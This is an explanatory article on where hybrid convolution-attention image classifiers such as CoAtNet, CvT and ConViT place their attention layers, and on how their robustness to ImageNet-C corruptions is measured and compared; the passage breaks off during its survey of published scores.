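# Corruption robustness of hybrid convolution-attention image classifiers, and where the attention layers should go

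## What are hybrid networks, and how is their robustness to image corruption measured?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A hybrid network is an image classifier that contains both convolution and self-attention, an operation borrowed from language processing. Through the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional networks. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) then showed that a network built on self-attention, the Vision Transformer (ViT), could match or beat them if it had enough training data. Most research on image classifiers uses ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 validation images for testing.

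Hybrid networks differ widely in where they place their attention layers. The placement might affect corruption robustness, which is how well a classifier copes with noise, blur, snow or heavy compression. Several studies report that self-attention improves corruption robustness, but *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) found the published results on this point inconsistent, partly because the scores do not all measure the same thing.

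### Convolution and self-attention

A classifier turns an image into a feature map, a grid in which each position holds a list of numbers (the channels). Convolution and self-attention both compute a new list at each position as a weighted sum of lists from other positions, but they get the weights from different sources.

Convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood, for example a 3×3 square, using the same learned weights at every position and for every image. In its simplest form, depthwise convolution, each channel has its own weights and does not mix with the others. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, write it as

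y_i = Σ w_(i−j) ⊙ x_j, summed over the positions j near i

where x_j is the input at position j and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. The weight depends only on the offset between i and j. If a cat moves two positions to the right in the feature map, its features therefore move with it, and Dai and colleagues connect this property with better results on small training sets.

Self-attention computes each output as a weighted average over positions, with weights calculated from the image's own features. The standard form comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned matrices turn the features at each position into a query, a key and a value. Multiplying the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score for how well the two match. A function called softmax converts all of i's scores into positive weights that add up to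 one, and the output at i is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Without the division by √d, long queries and keys would tend to give large scores. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one position, and the gradients would become tiny, which would slow training.

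Suppose position i has scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against three positions. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In another picture the scores might be 0, 2 and 1, which would change the weights even though the learned parameters are the same. A convolution uses the same weights for every picture. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, call convolution "data-agnostic" and attention "data-specific" for this reason.

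Global attention averages over the whole feature map. Some networks instead confine attention to small windows, which keeps the image-dependent weights but gives up the long reach. If attention helps on corrupted images, either the image-dependent weights or the long reach could be responsible.

### Blocks, stems and stages

Attention is usually part of a Transformer block, which first applies self-attention to mix information between positions, then a feed-forward layer to mix the channels at each position separately. The feed-forward layer consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. In the original design, its hidden layer is four times as wide as its input and output. Shortcuts add each part's input to its output, and normalisation keeps the values in range. Vaswani and colleagues note that the feed-forward layer is equivalent to two convolutions of kernel size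 1. These convolutions do not combine information from neighbouring positions, so they do not make a plain Transformer a hybrid.

A network's first layers, called the stem, turn pixels into the first feature map, which the blocks then process. In a ResNet, the convolutional baseline in most studies, the stem is a 7×7 convolution followed by pooling, and it shrinks a 224×224 image to 56×56 positions. A patchify stem cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and projects each one linearly. ViT typically uses patches of 16×16 pixels, which leaves 14×14 positions, and keeps that resolution throughout. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) replaced a ResNet's stem with a patchify stem using 4×4 patches, and clean accuracy (accuracy on uncorrupted test images) went from 79.4% to 79.5%.

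Most other networks work in stages, each a run of layers at one spatial resolution. *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) describes the common layout as it appears in ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network by Liu and colleagues. A 4×4 patchify stem is followed by four stages, and the resolution halves and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next. A 224-pixel image thus passes through grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 positions. Liu and colleagues gave the stages 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks, so the last two contain two thirds of the blocks.

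Attention placement can be late, early or interleaved. Late placement means attention in the last stages only, as in CoAtNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already built a simple version by feeding a ResNet's feature map into a Transformer. Early placement means the first stages already contain attention. Interleaved placement alternates attention with convolution through the network, as in Park and Kim's AlterNet and, in another form, in CvT and ConViT. The labels can overlap, because an interleaved network whose first stage contains attention also has early attention. A placement result is hard to interpret unless the paper states exactly which stages changed.

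### Why attention usually comes late

Global attention compares every position with every other, so a map with n positions needs n² comparisons. For a 224-pixel image the count falls steeply from stage to stage:

| Stage | Grid | Positions | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56×56 | 3,136 | about 9.8 million |
| 2 | 28×28 | 784 | about 615,000 |
| 3 | 14×14 | 196 | about 38,000 |
| 4 | 7×7 | 49 | about 2,400 |

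Halving the grid's side length divides the number of pairs of positions by 16, which matches the fourth-power growth that *Visformer* (2021) gives for self-attention blocks. The arithmetic falls by a factor closer to eight, because the channels double as the grid shrinks, making each comparison longer. The computation for a convolution grows only in proportion to the number of positions. By the fourth stage the difference has nearly disappeared, because a 7×7 convolution kernel has 49 weights per channel and global attention there averages over 49 positions.

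Dai and colleagues considered three ways to reduce the computation that attention requires: shrinking the feature map first, restricting attention to local windows, or using an approximate form of attention whose computation grows linearly. They chose to shrink the map because windowed attention ran very slowly on their hardware and a brief trial of linear attention did not give good results. An intermediate design in *Visformer* used attention at 28×28 as well, with the feature dimension halved there to keep computation similar across stages, but further experiments showed that self-attention does not work well at very large resolutions.

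These reasons for placing attention in the later layers concern computation and accuracy on uncorrupted images. They would make late attention the default even if it did nothing for robustness, so its popularity isn't evidence that it helps on corrupted images.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C

The standard test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by applying synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. It has 15 corruption types in four groups:

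- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes at five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight compression damage.

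Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions to be new to the classifier, and discouraged training on them. That condition is now hard to meet for networks trained on huge collections of web images, which, as *LAION-C* (2025) points out, already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. The paper also notes that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era tests are saturating. ImageNet-C remains more informative for networks trained only on ImageNet, which include many of the hybrids in the placement literature.

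CIFAR-100-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel images in 100 classes. It also has five severities. Wang and colleagues count 19 corruption types in the CIFAR versions, because these include four that ImageNet-C reserves for validation. Experiments on small images need less compute, and Park and Kim used CIFAR-100-C for some of their robustness tests. Scores on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are not comparable.

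### Mean corruption error and its rivals

Some corruptions are harder than others; fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's error on each type by the error of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. If E_(s,c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_(s,c) is AlexNet's, the corruption error for that type is

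CE_c = (E_(1,c) + … + E_(5,c)) / (A_(1,c) + … + A_(5,c))

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE_c values, normally written as a percentage. Lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and worse models can score higher. SqueezeNet, a very small network, scored 104.4.

A calculation with only two corruption types and invented error rates (in percent) shows how it works:

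| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, model | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Noise, AlexNet | 64 | 72 | 80 | 88 | 96 | 400 |
| Brightness, model | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 35 | 130 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 45 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 260 |

The corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5% for noise and 130/260 = 50% for brightness, and the mCE is their average, 56.25%.

Mean corrupted accuracy is the model's accuracy averaged over all corruption types and severities, without reference to AlexNet. The example model has average errors of 50% on noise and 26% on brightness, so its mean corrupted accuracy is 62%. A second invented model, with average errors of 43% on noise and 32% on brightness, has a slightly better mean corrupted accuracy of 62.5% but a worse mCE of 57.6%. Its mCE is worse because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness than on noise, so each point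 of error on brightness adds more to the mCE.

The retention rate is a model's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean images, so a mediocre model can still have a high retention rate. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022), ConvNeXt-T, the small version of ConvNeXt, reached 82.1% accuracy on clean images and 59.1% on corrupted ones, with an mCE of 54.8. A small ViT reached 79.9% and 58.1%, with an mCE of 56.2. ConvNeXt-T had better corrupted accuracy and mCE, but the ViT had a higher retention rate, 73% to 72%. Zhou and colleagues rely on a similar comparison of retention rates when they say that Transformers that use global attention have an edge in robustness.

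The margins are also small. The same paper elsewhere gives ConvNeXt-T an mCE of 53.2, and its two figures for that model differ by more than the scores of the two models being compared. Such small discrepancies are common between papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, and specifies which set of AlexNet numbers it divides by.

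### What a fair placement test holds fixed

Corrupted accuracy tends to rise with clean accuracy. A classifier that gets a clean image wrong will usually also get it wrong under snow, and at the mildest severities many corrupted images hardly differ from the originals. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better general accuracy mostly explained the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, compared with AlexNet's 100. On a relative version of the score, which first subtracts each model's clean error, ResNet-50 scored 105.0, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did.

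Clean accuracy does not fully determine robustness to corruption. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, made more clean errors than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE, 73.4. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) compared a ViT and a ResNet-50 with almost equal clean accuracy, 81.4% and 81.2%, and found corrupted accuracies of 58.9% and 52.0%. This gap of nearly seven points can't confidently be attributed to attention, because the two networks were pre-trained on different data. Benz and colleagues concede that other factors are nearly impossible to rule out with publicly available models.

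A test of placement therefore has to hold at least size and compute constant while changing where the attention layers go. Size matters because going from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-161 lowered the mCE from 73.4 to 66.4 with no change in the type of operator. Compute needs separate control because an attention block uses far more of it per parameter in an early stage than in a late one, so two networks with equal parameter counts can differ greatly in compute.

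The training recipe (augmentation, optimiser, schedule and image resolution) matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% by training it for 300 epochs instead of 90, with a newer optimiser and heavier augmentation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a similar modern recipe, without changing any layers, its mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.7, a drop five times the gap between ConvNeXt-T and the small ViT above. Any comparison between a new hybrid and an old published baseline therefore mixes the effects of architecture and training recipe.

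Image resolution is part of the training recipe, but it is worth checking separately. One of Dai and colleagues' networks scored 82.4% on clean ImageNet at 224 pixels and 84.2% at 384. The larger image also multiplies the number of pairs of positions in global attention by about 8.6, so networks run at different resolutions are no longer matched in compute.

Corruption robustness should be measured separately from adversarial robustness, because the two measures can rank networks in opposite orders. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered, within a small limit, to make a specific classifier fail. It measures the worst case, whereas ImageNet-C averages over corruptions that don't depend on the classifier. In tests by Benz and colleagues, a large MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolution nor attention between positions, did worse on ImageNet-C than a ResNet-50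 pre-trained on a billion-image collection, with an mCE of 75.8 against 60.5. But a standard gradient-based attack that could shift each pixel value by at most 0.3/255 fooled the Mixer on 67.3% of images and the ResNet on 90.2%.

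## Where do CoAtNet, CvT and ConViT put convolution and attention?

CoAtNet, CvT and ConViT, all from 2021, combine convolution and attention at different levels of the network, so moving the attention would mean something different in each. Following a 224-pixel image through all three shows the differences.

### CoAtNet: separate stages for each operator

CoAtNet has five stages, S0 to S4. The stem, S0, uses two 3×3 convolutional layers to reduce the image to 112×112 positions. S1 and S2 consist of convolution blocks at 56×56 and 28×28, and S3 and S4 consist of Transformer blocks at 14×14 and 7×7. In the smallest version, CoAtNet-0, S1 to S4 have 2, 3, 5 and 2 blocks. On entry to S1 and S2, a convolution that moves two positions at a time shrinks the map. On entry to S3 and S4, max pooling shrinks it by keeping the largest value in each small window. The network averages the last feature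 map over its 49 positions and classifies the image from that average.

CoAtNet's convolution blocks are MBConv blocks. Each one widens its input to four times as many channels, applies a 3×3 depthwise convolution and narrows the result again. It also contains a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which averages each channel over the whole map and uses the averages to scale channels up or down. The convolution half of CoAtNet therefore already has some image-dependent weights, but each of them scales all positions in a channel equally.

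The Transformer blocks use relative attention, which adds a position term to the usual content score before the softmax. Without the query, key and value matrices, which Dai and colleagues also leave out for simplicity, the output at position i is

y_i = Σ_j A_ij x_j, where A_ij = exp(x_i·x_j + w_(i−j)) / Σ_k exp(x_i·x_k + w_(i−k))

The product x_i·x_j is the content score. The term w_(i−j) is a learned number that depends only on the offset between them, so it is the same everywhere on the map and in every picture, as a convolution weight would be. It covers far more offsets than a 3×3 kernel does. On a 14×14 grid the offsets run from −13 to 13 in each direction, which makes 27×27 = 729 values of w for each attention head. (A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side, each with its own query, key and value matrices, before combining their outputs.)

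Adding w inside the exponential multiplies a position's weight by e^w before normalisation. The content scores of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If w is 1 for the second position and 0 for the other two, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. If the three content scores were equal, the weights would be 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 in every picture, which is a fixed kernel. This kernel is more restricted than a convolution's because softmax weights are always positive, while convolution weights can also be negative.

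Removing the position term lowered clean accuracy from 84.1% to 83.8% when Dai and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, the drop was 0.5 points.

### How CoAtNet got its stage layout

Dai and colleagues chose the layout by comparing five networks of similar size and compute. They named four of them after the contents of stages S1 to S4, with C for convolution and T for Transformer. C-C-C-C uses convolution in all four stages, while the other three use Transformer blocks in the last stage (C-C-C-T), the last two (C-C-T-T) or the last three (C-T-T-T). The fifth, ViT_REL, had ViT's patchify stem followed by relative attention throughout. They trained every network without augmentation or regularisation, once for 300 epochs on ImageNet and once for 3 epochs on JFT, a Google collection of more than 300 million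 images.

The ImageNet runs measured generalisation, meaning how well the fit to the training images carried over to accuracy on held-out images. The held-out images were clean, so these runs did not measure corruption robustness. The JFT runs measured capacity, the ability to fit a very large training set.

| Criterion | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Generalisation (ImageNet) | C-C-C-C ≈ C-C-C-T ≥ C-C-T-T > C-T-T-T ≫ ViT_REL |
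| Capacity (JFT) | C-C-T-T ≈ C-T-T-T > ViT_REL > C-C-C-T > C-C-C-C |

Networks with more convolution generalised better, but the two with the most convolution had the least capacity. ViT_REL generalised poorly and had only moderate capacity, despite having the most attention. Dai and colleagues suspect that its stem discards too much detail by shrinking the image 16-fold in one step. Because ViT_REL differs from the others in its stem as well as its operators, its results are weak evidence about attention in early stages.

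That left C-C-T-T and C-T-T-T, which differ only in S2. To separate them, the researchers took both networks after JFT training and trained them on ImageNet for another 30 epochs:

| | C-C-T-T | C-T-T-T |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on JFT | 34.40 | 34.36 |
| ImageNet accuracy at 224 pixels | 82.39% | 81.78% |
| ImageNet accuracy at 384 pixels | 84.23% | 84.02% |

C-C-T-T led by 0.6 points at the lower resolution and 0.2 at the higher. It also avoids the computation of attention at 28×28, so it was a sensible choice on these criteria. The number of blocks in each stage mattered about as much as the type of stage. Splitting 20 blocks between S2 and S3 as 6 and 14 gave 84.1% clean accuracy, 8 and 12 gave 84.0%, and 2 and 18 gave 83.4%. In the two largest CoAtNets, S3 contains both operators, with 8 MBConv blocks and 42 Transformer blocks.

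Dai and colleagues did not measure corruption error when choosing this layout. Google's *Toward Fast and Accurate Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, a post about the work, likewise explains the stacking by the capacity and computation that each stage requires. The comparison excluded most possible placements. S1 was always convolutional, and convolution stages had to come before Transformer stages, because Dai and colleagues assumed that convolution is better at processing the local patterns common in early stages. They never trained a T-T-C-C or C-T-C-T network, so their results cannot rule out such layouts, even for clean images.

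### CvT: convolution inside every attention block

*CvT* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) adds convolution to ViT in two places. The network has three stages, with 56×56, 28×28 and 14×14 positions. In CvT-13, one of the two basic versions, the stages have 1, 2 and 10 blocks and 64, 192 and 384 channels.

Each CvT stage starts with a convolutional token embedding, where a "token" is the list of features at one position. In the first stage, this is a 7×7 convolution that moves four pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows share three rows or columns of pixels. A patchify stem with 4×4 patches would produce the same 56×56 grid without the overlap. The second and third stages each start with a 3×3 convolution that also has overlapping windows and moves two positions at a time, halving the grid's height and width.

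The other change is inside the attention block. ViT's linear maps compute each query, key and value from a single position. CvT puts the tokens back on their grid and runs a 3×3 depthwise convolution over them, followed by a normalisation step and a 1×1 convolution that mixes the channels. It does this separately for queries, keys and values, then applies attention in the usual way. Each attention score therefore depends on two small neighbourhoods, and the values that attention averages already combine nearby tokens. The depthwise convolution adds few weights. With 384 channels, it has 3,456, while the linear map it accompanies has 147,456.

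The convolutions also reduce the computation that attention needs. Those for keys and values move two positions at a time, which leaves a quarter as many keys and values. In the first stage, 3,136 queries meet 784 keys, so the layer compares about 2.5 million pairs instead of 9.8 million. This lets CvT use global attention on a 56×56 grid, where CoAtNet uses only convolution. It also lowers clean accuracy, but the CvT paper gives inconsistent figures for the loss. Its table shows a fall from 82.3% to 81.6% as compute drops from 6.55 to 4.53 billion operations, while its text gives a loss of 0.3 points.

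Attention alone ignores token order, so reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs in the same way. ViT therefore adds a learned position embedding to each token. CvT doesn't need these embeddings. CvT-13 reached 81.5% accuracy with them at every stage and 81.6% with none. When Wu and colleagues removed the embeddings from DeiT-S, a ViT with a training recipe tuned for ImageNet alone, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.0%. CvT's convolutions evidently supply the spatial information that the embeddings would otherwise carry.

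Wu and colleagues also removed the two kinds of convolution one at a time. Replacing the overlapping embeddings with non-overlapping patches took CvT-13 from 81.6% to 80.7%, and about half of that loss came back when they restored position embeddings. Replacing the convolutions for queries, keys and values with linear maps gave 80.6%. They then put these convolutions back stage by stage:

| Stages with convolutional queries, keys and values | Blocks affected | Clean accuracy |
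|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 80.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 80.8% |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 81.0% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 13 | 81.6% |

The third stage brought the largest gain, but it also has ten of the thirteen blocks. Per block, the gain was largest in the first stage, although a difference of 0.2 points is too small to support a strong conclusion. The experiment varied only the placement of convolution and left attention in the same place in all four networks.

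The hypothesis behind CvT was that adding convolutions would improve both the performance and the robustness of ViT. The paper's experiments measure clean accuracy, transfer to other datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet V2, a second test set of ordinary photographs, but none of them uses corrupted images. *Evaluating Graphical Perception Capabilities of Vision Transformers* (2026), which tests CvT, nevertheless describes it as a network whose added convolutions bring robustness and performance at lower computational cost.

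### How attention can reproduce a convolution

ConViT relies on a proof by Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*. They showed that an attention layer with K² heads can compute any K×K convolution if its scores include a suitable position term.

An attention layer with nine heads can reproduce a 3×3 convolution. Setting the query and key matrices to zero removes the content scores, so the attention weights depend on position alone. Each head then gets one of the nine offsets in the kernel, with position scores that put all its weight on the position at that offset. The head for "one up, one left", for example, copies the features of the upper-left neighbour. The layer multiplies each head's copy by a learned matrix, which can be set equal to the convolution's weights for that offset. The sum of the nine results equals the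 convolution's output.

A simple position score concentrates a head in this way:

score(δ) = −α‖δ − Δ‖²

Here δ is the offset from the query's position to another position, Δ is the offset assigned to the head, and α is the locality strength. The score is highest at δ = Δ and falls with distance from Δ. Expanding the square gives −α(‖δ‖² − 2Δ₁δ₁ − 2Δ₂δ₂) plus a constant. Softmax cancels the constant, so three numbers are enough to describe each offset: ‖δ‖², δ₁ and δ₂.

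The match to a convolution is exact only in the limit as α goes to infinity. Away from the borders of the map, a head with α = 1 puts about 32% of its weight on its assigned position and 12% on each of the four positions next to it. The assigned position gets 62% with α = 2 and 97% with α = 5.

The proof covers a convolution only if each attention head has at least as many channels as the convolution outputs. Ordinary networks often don't meet this condition, because most Transformers divide their channels among the heads. A layer with 432 channels and nine heads has 48 channels per head, so the theorem covers convolutions with up to 48 output channels.

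Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?*, extended the result from pixels to patches, which are what ViT and ConViT process. A convolution over pixels can reach across the border of a patch, but if the kernel is less than twice as wide as a patch, it never reaches beyond the eight surrounding patches. Nine heads are therefore enough, and they proved that eight are too few. With pixels as tokens, a 5×5 convolution needs 25 heads. Their construction requires a position term separate from the content score, so it does not work for a layer that has only ViT's position embeddings, which are mixed into the features.

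To see what attention learns, rather than what it can express, Cordonnier and colleagues trained a six-layer network with nine attention heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. In a version that used only position scores, the heads started at random offsets and settled into a grid around the query. Heads in the first two layers stayed close to the query, while those in deeper layers spread further out. This version matched a small ResNet at 93.8% clean accuracy but needed 6.2 billion operations, compared with the ResNet's 1.1 billion. When the scores also included content, some heads in the second and third layers still attended to a fixed offset regardless of the image. A trained attention layer therefore does not necessarily do anything a convolution could not.

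### ConViT: attention that starts out close to convolution

d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, used this construction as a starting point for training. Their network has ViT's plain layout, with 16×16-pixel patches and a 14×14 grid throughout its twelve blocks. The first ten blocks use gated positional self-attention (GPSA) and the last two use ordinary attention. Between the two groups the network adds a class token, an extra token that collects information from the patches and serves to predict the label.

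A GPSA head computes two sets of attention weights and mixes them:

A = (1 − σ(λ)) · softmax(content scores) + σ(λ) · softmax(position scores)

The content scores come from queries and keys as usual, and the position scores have the form −α‖δ − Δ‖². The gate σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) lies between 0 and 1. Each head learns its own λ and position parameters.

Suppose a head's position scores give three positions weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The content weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in one picture and 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 in another, as in the earlier example. Two values of λ lead to quite different behaviour:

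| λ | Gate σ(λ) | Weights in picture 1 | Weights in picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22, 0.72, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.84, 0.10 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.64, 0.28, 0.09 | 0.09, 0.68, 0.24 |

With λ = 1, the second position dominates in both pictures, so the head acts much like one weight of a convolution. With λ = −3, the largest weight moves from the first position to the second when the picture changes, as in ordinary attention.

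CoAtNet adds its content and position scores inside one softmax, whereas ConViT's GPSA applies softmax to each and adds the results. With a single softmax, a layer initialized to focus on fixed offsets has position scores so large that the content scores hardly affect the result. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a ConViT this way, it outperformed DeiT early in training, but its attention remained insensitive to content and DeiT eventually performed better. This need not be a problem for CoAtNet, since Dai and colleagues describe no such convolution-like initialization.

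The tiny, small and base versions of ConViT have 4, 9 and 16 heads, to imitate 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 kernels. Every λ starts at 1, because a much larger value might leave the network stuck in its convolutional state. A copy of the code on Hugging Face sets the locality strength to 1 by default. With both settings, a head initially gives its assigned patch only about 23% of its weight (0.73 × 0.32), and the rest goes to nearby patches and the content term. ConViT therefore starts as something closer to a blurred convolution with random filters than to an exact convolution. The imitation is also coarse because offsets are measured in patches rather than pixels. A 3×3 arrangement of heads spans 48×48 pixels of the image, compared with 7×7 for CvT's first convolution.

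### What ConViT's gates learned

After 300 epochs on ImageNet, the average gate in the small ConViT had fallen in every GPSA layer. In layers 6 to 10 it was near zero, so those layers practically ignored position. In layers 1 to 5, some heads kept high gates and others did not. The tiny version used position up to layer 4 and the base version up to layer 6. Training therefore produced roughly the order that Dai and colleagues built into CoAtNet, with convolution-like processing early and content-based attention late, though ConViT's early layers still mixed the two.

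d'Ascoli and colleagues checked how much the trained network relied on each term by forcing the gates of the tiny ConViT to 1 or 0 at test time. Its normal clean accuracy was 73.1%.

| GPSA layers changed | Position only | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| first 3 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| first 5 | 35.0% | 53.1% |
| all 10 | 1.3% | 46.8% |

The two terms mattered about equally in the first three layers, but content mattered much more in later layers. The network could not adapt to the change, so these figures show what it had learned to depend on. A network trained from scratch without one of the terms would probably lose less.

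Retraining with parts removed gives a better idea of what each part contributes. For this the researchers used a larger small model, ConViT-S+, with 48 million parameters, and a DeiT of the same size:

| Version | All of ImageNet | 10% of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConViT-S+ | 82.2% | 59.7% |
| gates fixed at an equal mix | 82.0% | 57.4% |
| no convolutional start | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| neither | 81.6% | 54.6% |
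| DeiT of the same size | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| convolutional start, attention frozen in the first ten layers | 78.6% | 54.3% |

On the full dataset, ConViT leads DeiT by 3.1 points, and a separate position term in the layers accounts for 2.5 of them, without learned gates or convolutional initialization. The lead may be inflated, because the DeiT in this comparison scored lower than the ordinary DeiT-S, which reached 79.8% with fewer than half as many parameters. Convolutional initialization is more clearly useful when training images are scarce.

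The frozen network is the most relevant to placement. In its first ten layers, only the feed-forward parts could learn, while attention stayed in its random, convolution-like starting state. Only the last two layers had learned attention, yet clean accuracy on the full dataset was only half a point below DeiT's. This is nearly a test of late placement, and it suggests that learned attention in the early layers adds little on clean images. d'Ascoli and colleagues did not repeat the test on corrupted images. *Transformed CNNs* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2021) later showed that GPSA can also start from trained convolutions.

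### Three meanings of "hybrid"

Among these hybrids, CoAtNet puts convolution and attention in separate stages, CvT puts convolution inside its attention blocks, and ConViT uses attention layers that start out as approximate convolutions. AlterNet is closest to CoAtNet because it also keeps the two operators in separate blocks, but it alternates the blocks instead of grouping them into stages.

Where a network puts convolution and attention affects what an experiment can test. In CoAtNet, a researcher can swap a convolution stage for an attention stage and match the size and compute. In CvT, a researcher can remove the convolution from a block and keep the attention, but the convolutions that produce queries and keys would serve no purpose without the attention. In ConViT, the boundary between the two operators moves during training, and no layer except the patchify stem has to behave as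 a convolution. The three networks also differ in their stems and resolutions, so comparing their corruption errors would not isolate the effect of placement.

| Part of the network | CoAtNet | CvT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | two 3×3 convolutions | overlapping 7×7 convolution | 16×16 patchify stem |
| 56×56 positions | convolution | attention with convolutional queries, keys and values | none |
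| 28×28 positions | convolution | attention with convolutional queries, keys and values | none |
| 14×14 positions | relative attention | attention with convolutional queries, keys and values | ten GPSA layers, then two ordinary attention layers |
| 7×7 positions | relative attention | none | none |
| Placement of attention | late | every block of all three stages, with convolution inside the blocks | every layer, with position used mainly in the first half |

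## How do published hybrids score on corrupted images?

Of the three networks just described, only ConViT has well-documented scores on ImageNet-C. DeiT is the obvious comparison because it has the same plain layout but uses ordinary attention in every block.

### ConViT against DeiT

*Transformed CNNs* (d'Ascoli and colleagues) gives the mean ImageNet-C accuracy of both networks in two sizes. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives their mCE in those two sizes and a tiny one. All six models were trained on ImageNet alone.

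| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.7 million | 72.2% | – | 71.1 |
| ConViT-Ti | 5.7 million | 73.3% | – | 68.4 |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 79.9% | 55.4% | 54.6 |
| ConViT-S | 28 million | 81.5% | 59.5% | 49.8 |
| DeiT-B | 87 million | 82.0% | 60.7% | 48.5 |
| ConViT-B | 87 million | 82.4% | 61.9% | 46.9 |

ConViT does better at every size. Its largest lead is 4.1 points of accuracy on corrupted images, at the small size, where it also has a quarter more parameters and needs about 17% more computation. The base models are almost equal in parameters and computation, and ConViT's lead shrinks to 1.2 points, some of which probably comes from its slightly better clean accuracy.

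Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) later ran 326 published models through one pipeline in *Beyond Accuracy* and found smaller differences. On corrupted images, the tiny, small and base ConViTs kept 62%, 73% and 75% of their clean accuracy, and the DeiTs kept 61%, 71% and 75%. These figures imply that DeiT-S scores roughly 57% on corrupted images, a point or two above its score in *Transformed CNNs*, so even ConViT's lead at the small size is uncertain.

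A simpler explanation for part of ConViT's lead is that it has more attention heads than DeiT, four against three at the tiny size. Mao and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti with different numbers of heads while keeping the total number of channels fixed. With four heads, its mCE fell from 71.1 to 69.0, close to ConViT-Ti's 68.4. With eight heads, it fell to 67.7, lower than ConViT-Ti's, still with ordinary attention. They ran this test only at the tiny size, so the effect of ConViT's extra heads at the small and base sizes is unknown.

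Mao and colleagues also built their own hybrid, the Robust Vision Transformer (RVT), which has a convolutional stem, convolutions inside its feed-forward layers, and several changes unrelated to convolution. RVT-S has an mCE of 50.1 with the same 22 million parameters as DeiT-S and nearly the same compute, so it gets almost all of ConViT-S's improvement without the extra size. The base-size RVT scores 47.3, between the base-size ConViT and DeiT.

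A second version, RVT*, adds position-dependent scaling of the attention scores and a new augmentation that alters individual patches. RVT-S* reaches an mCE of 49.4. One of the patch alterations is Gaussian noise, which is also an ImageNet-C corruption, so the test corruptions were not all new to the model. The same two additions lowered DeiT-Ti's mCE from 71.1 to 67.9 without any convolution, a larger improvement than the gap between DeiT-Ti and ConViT-Ti.

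ConViT and DeiT both have attention in every block, so comparing them can't show which stages should contain it. Even a large and certain advantage for ConViT would only be evidence about the kind of attention or its convolution-like starting point.

### The missing scores for CvT and CoAtNet

Reliable ImageNet-C scores for CvT and CoAtNet are hard to find. Mao and colleagues' comparison includes neither network, and the CvT paper has no tests on corrupted images.

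CoAtNet appears in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large study that includes corrupted images. The study covers robust fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained network further on a new task so that it also resists attacks. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained backbones (networks without their final classification layer), each on six small datasets of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images.

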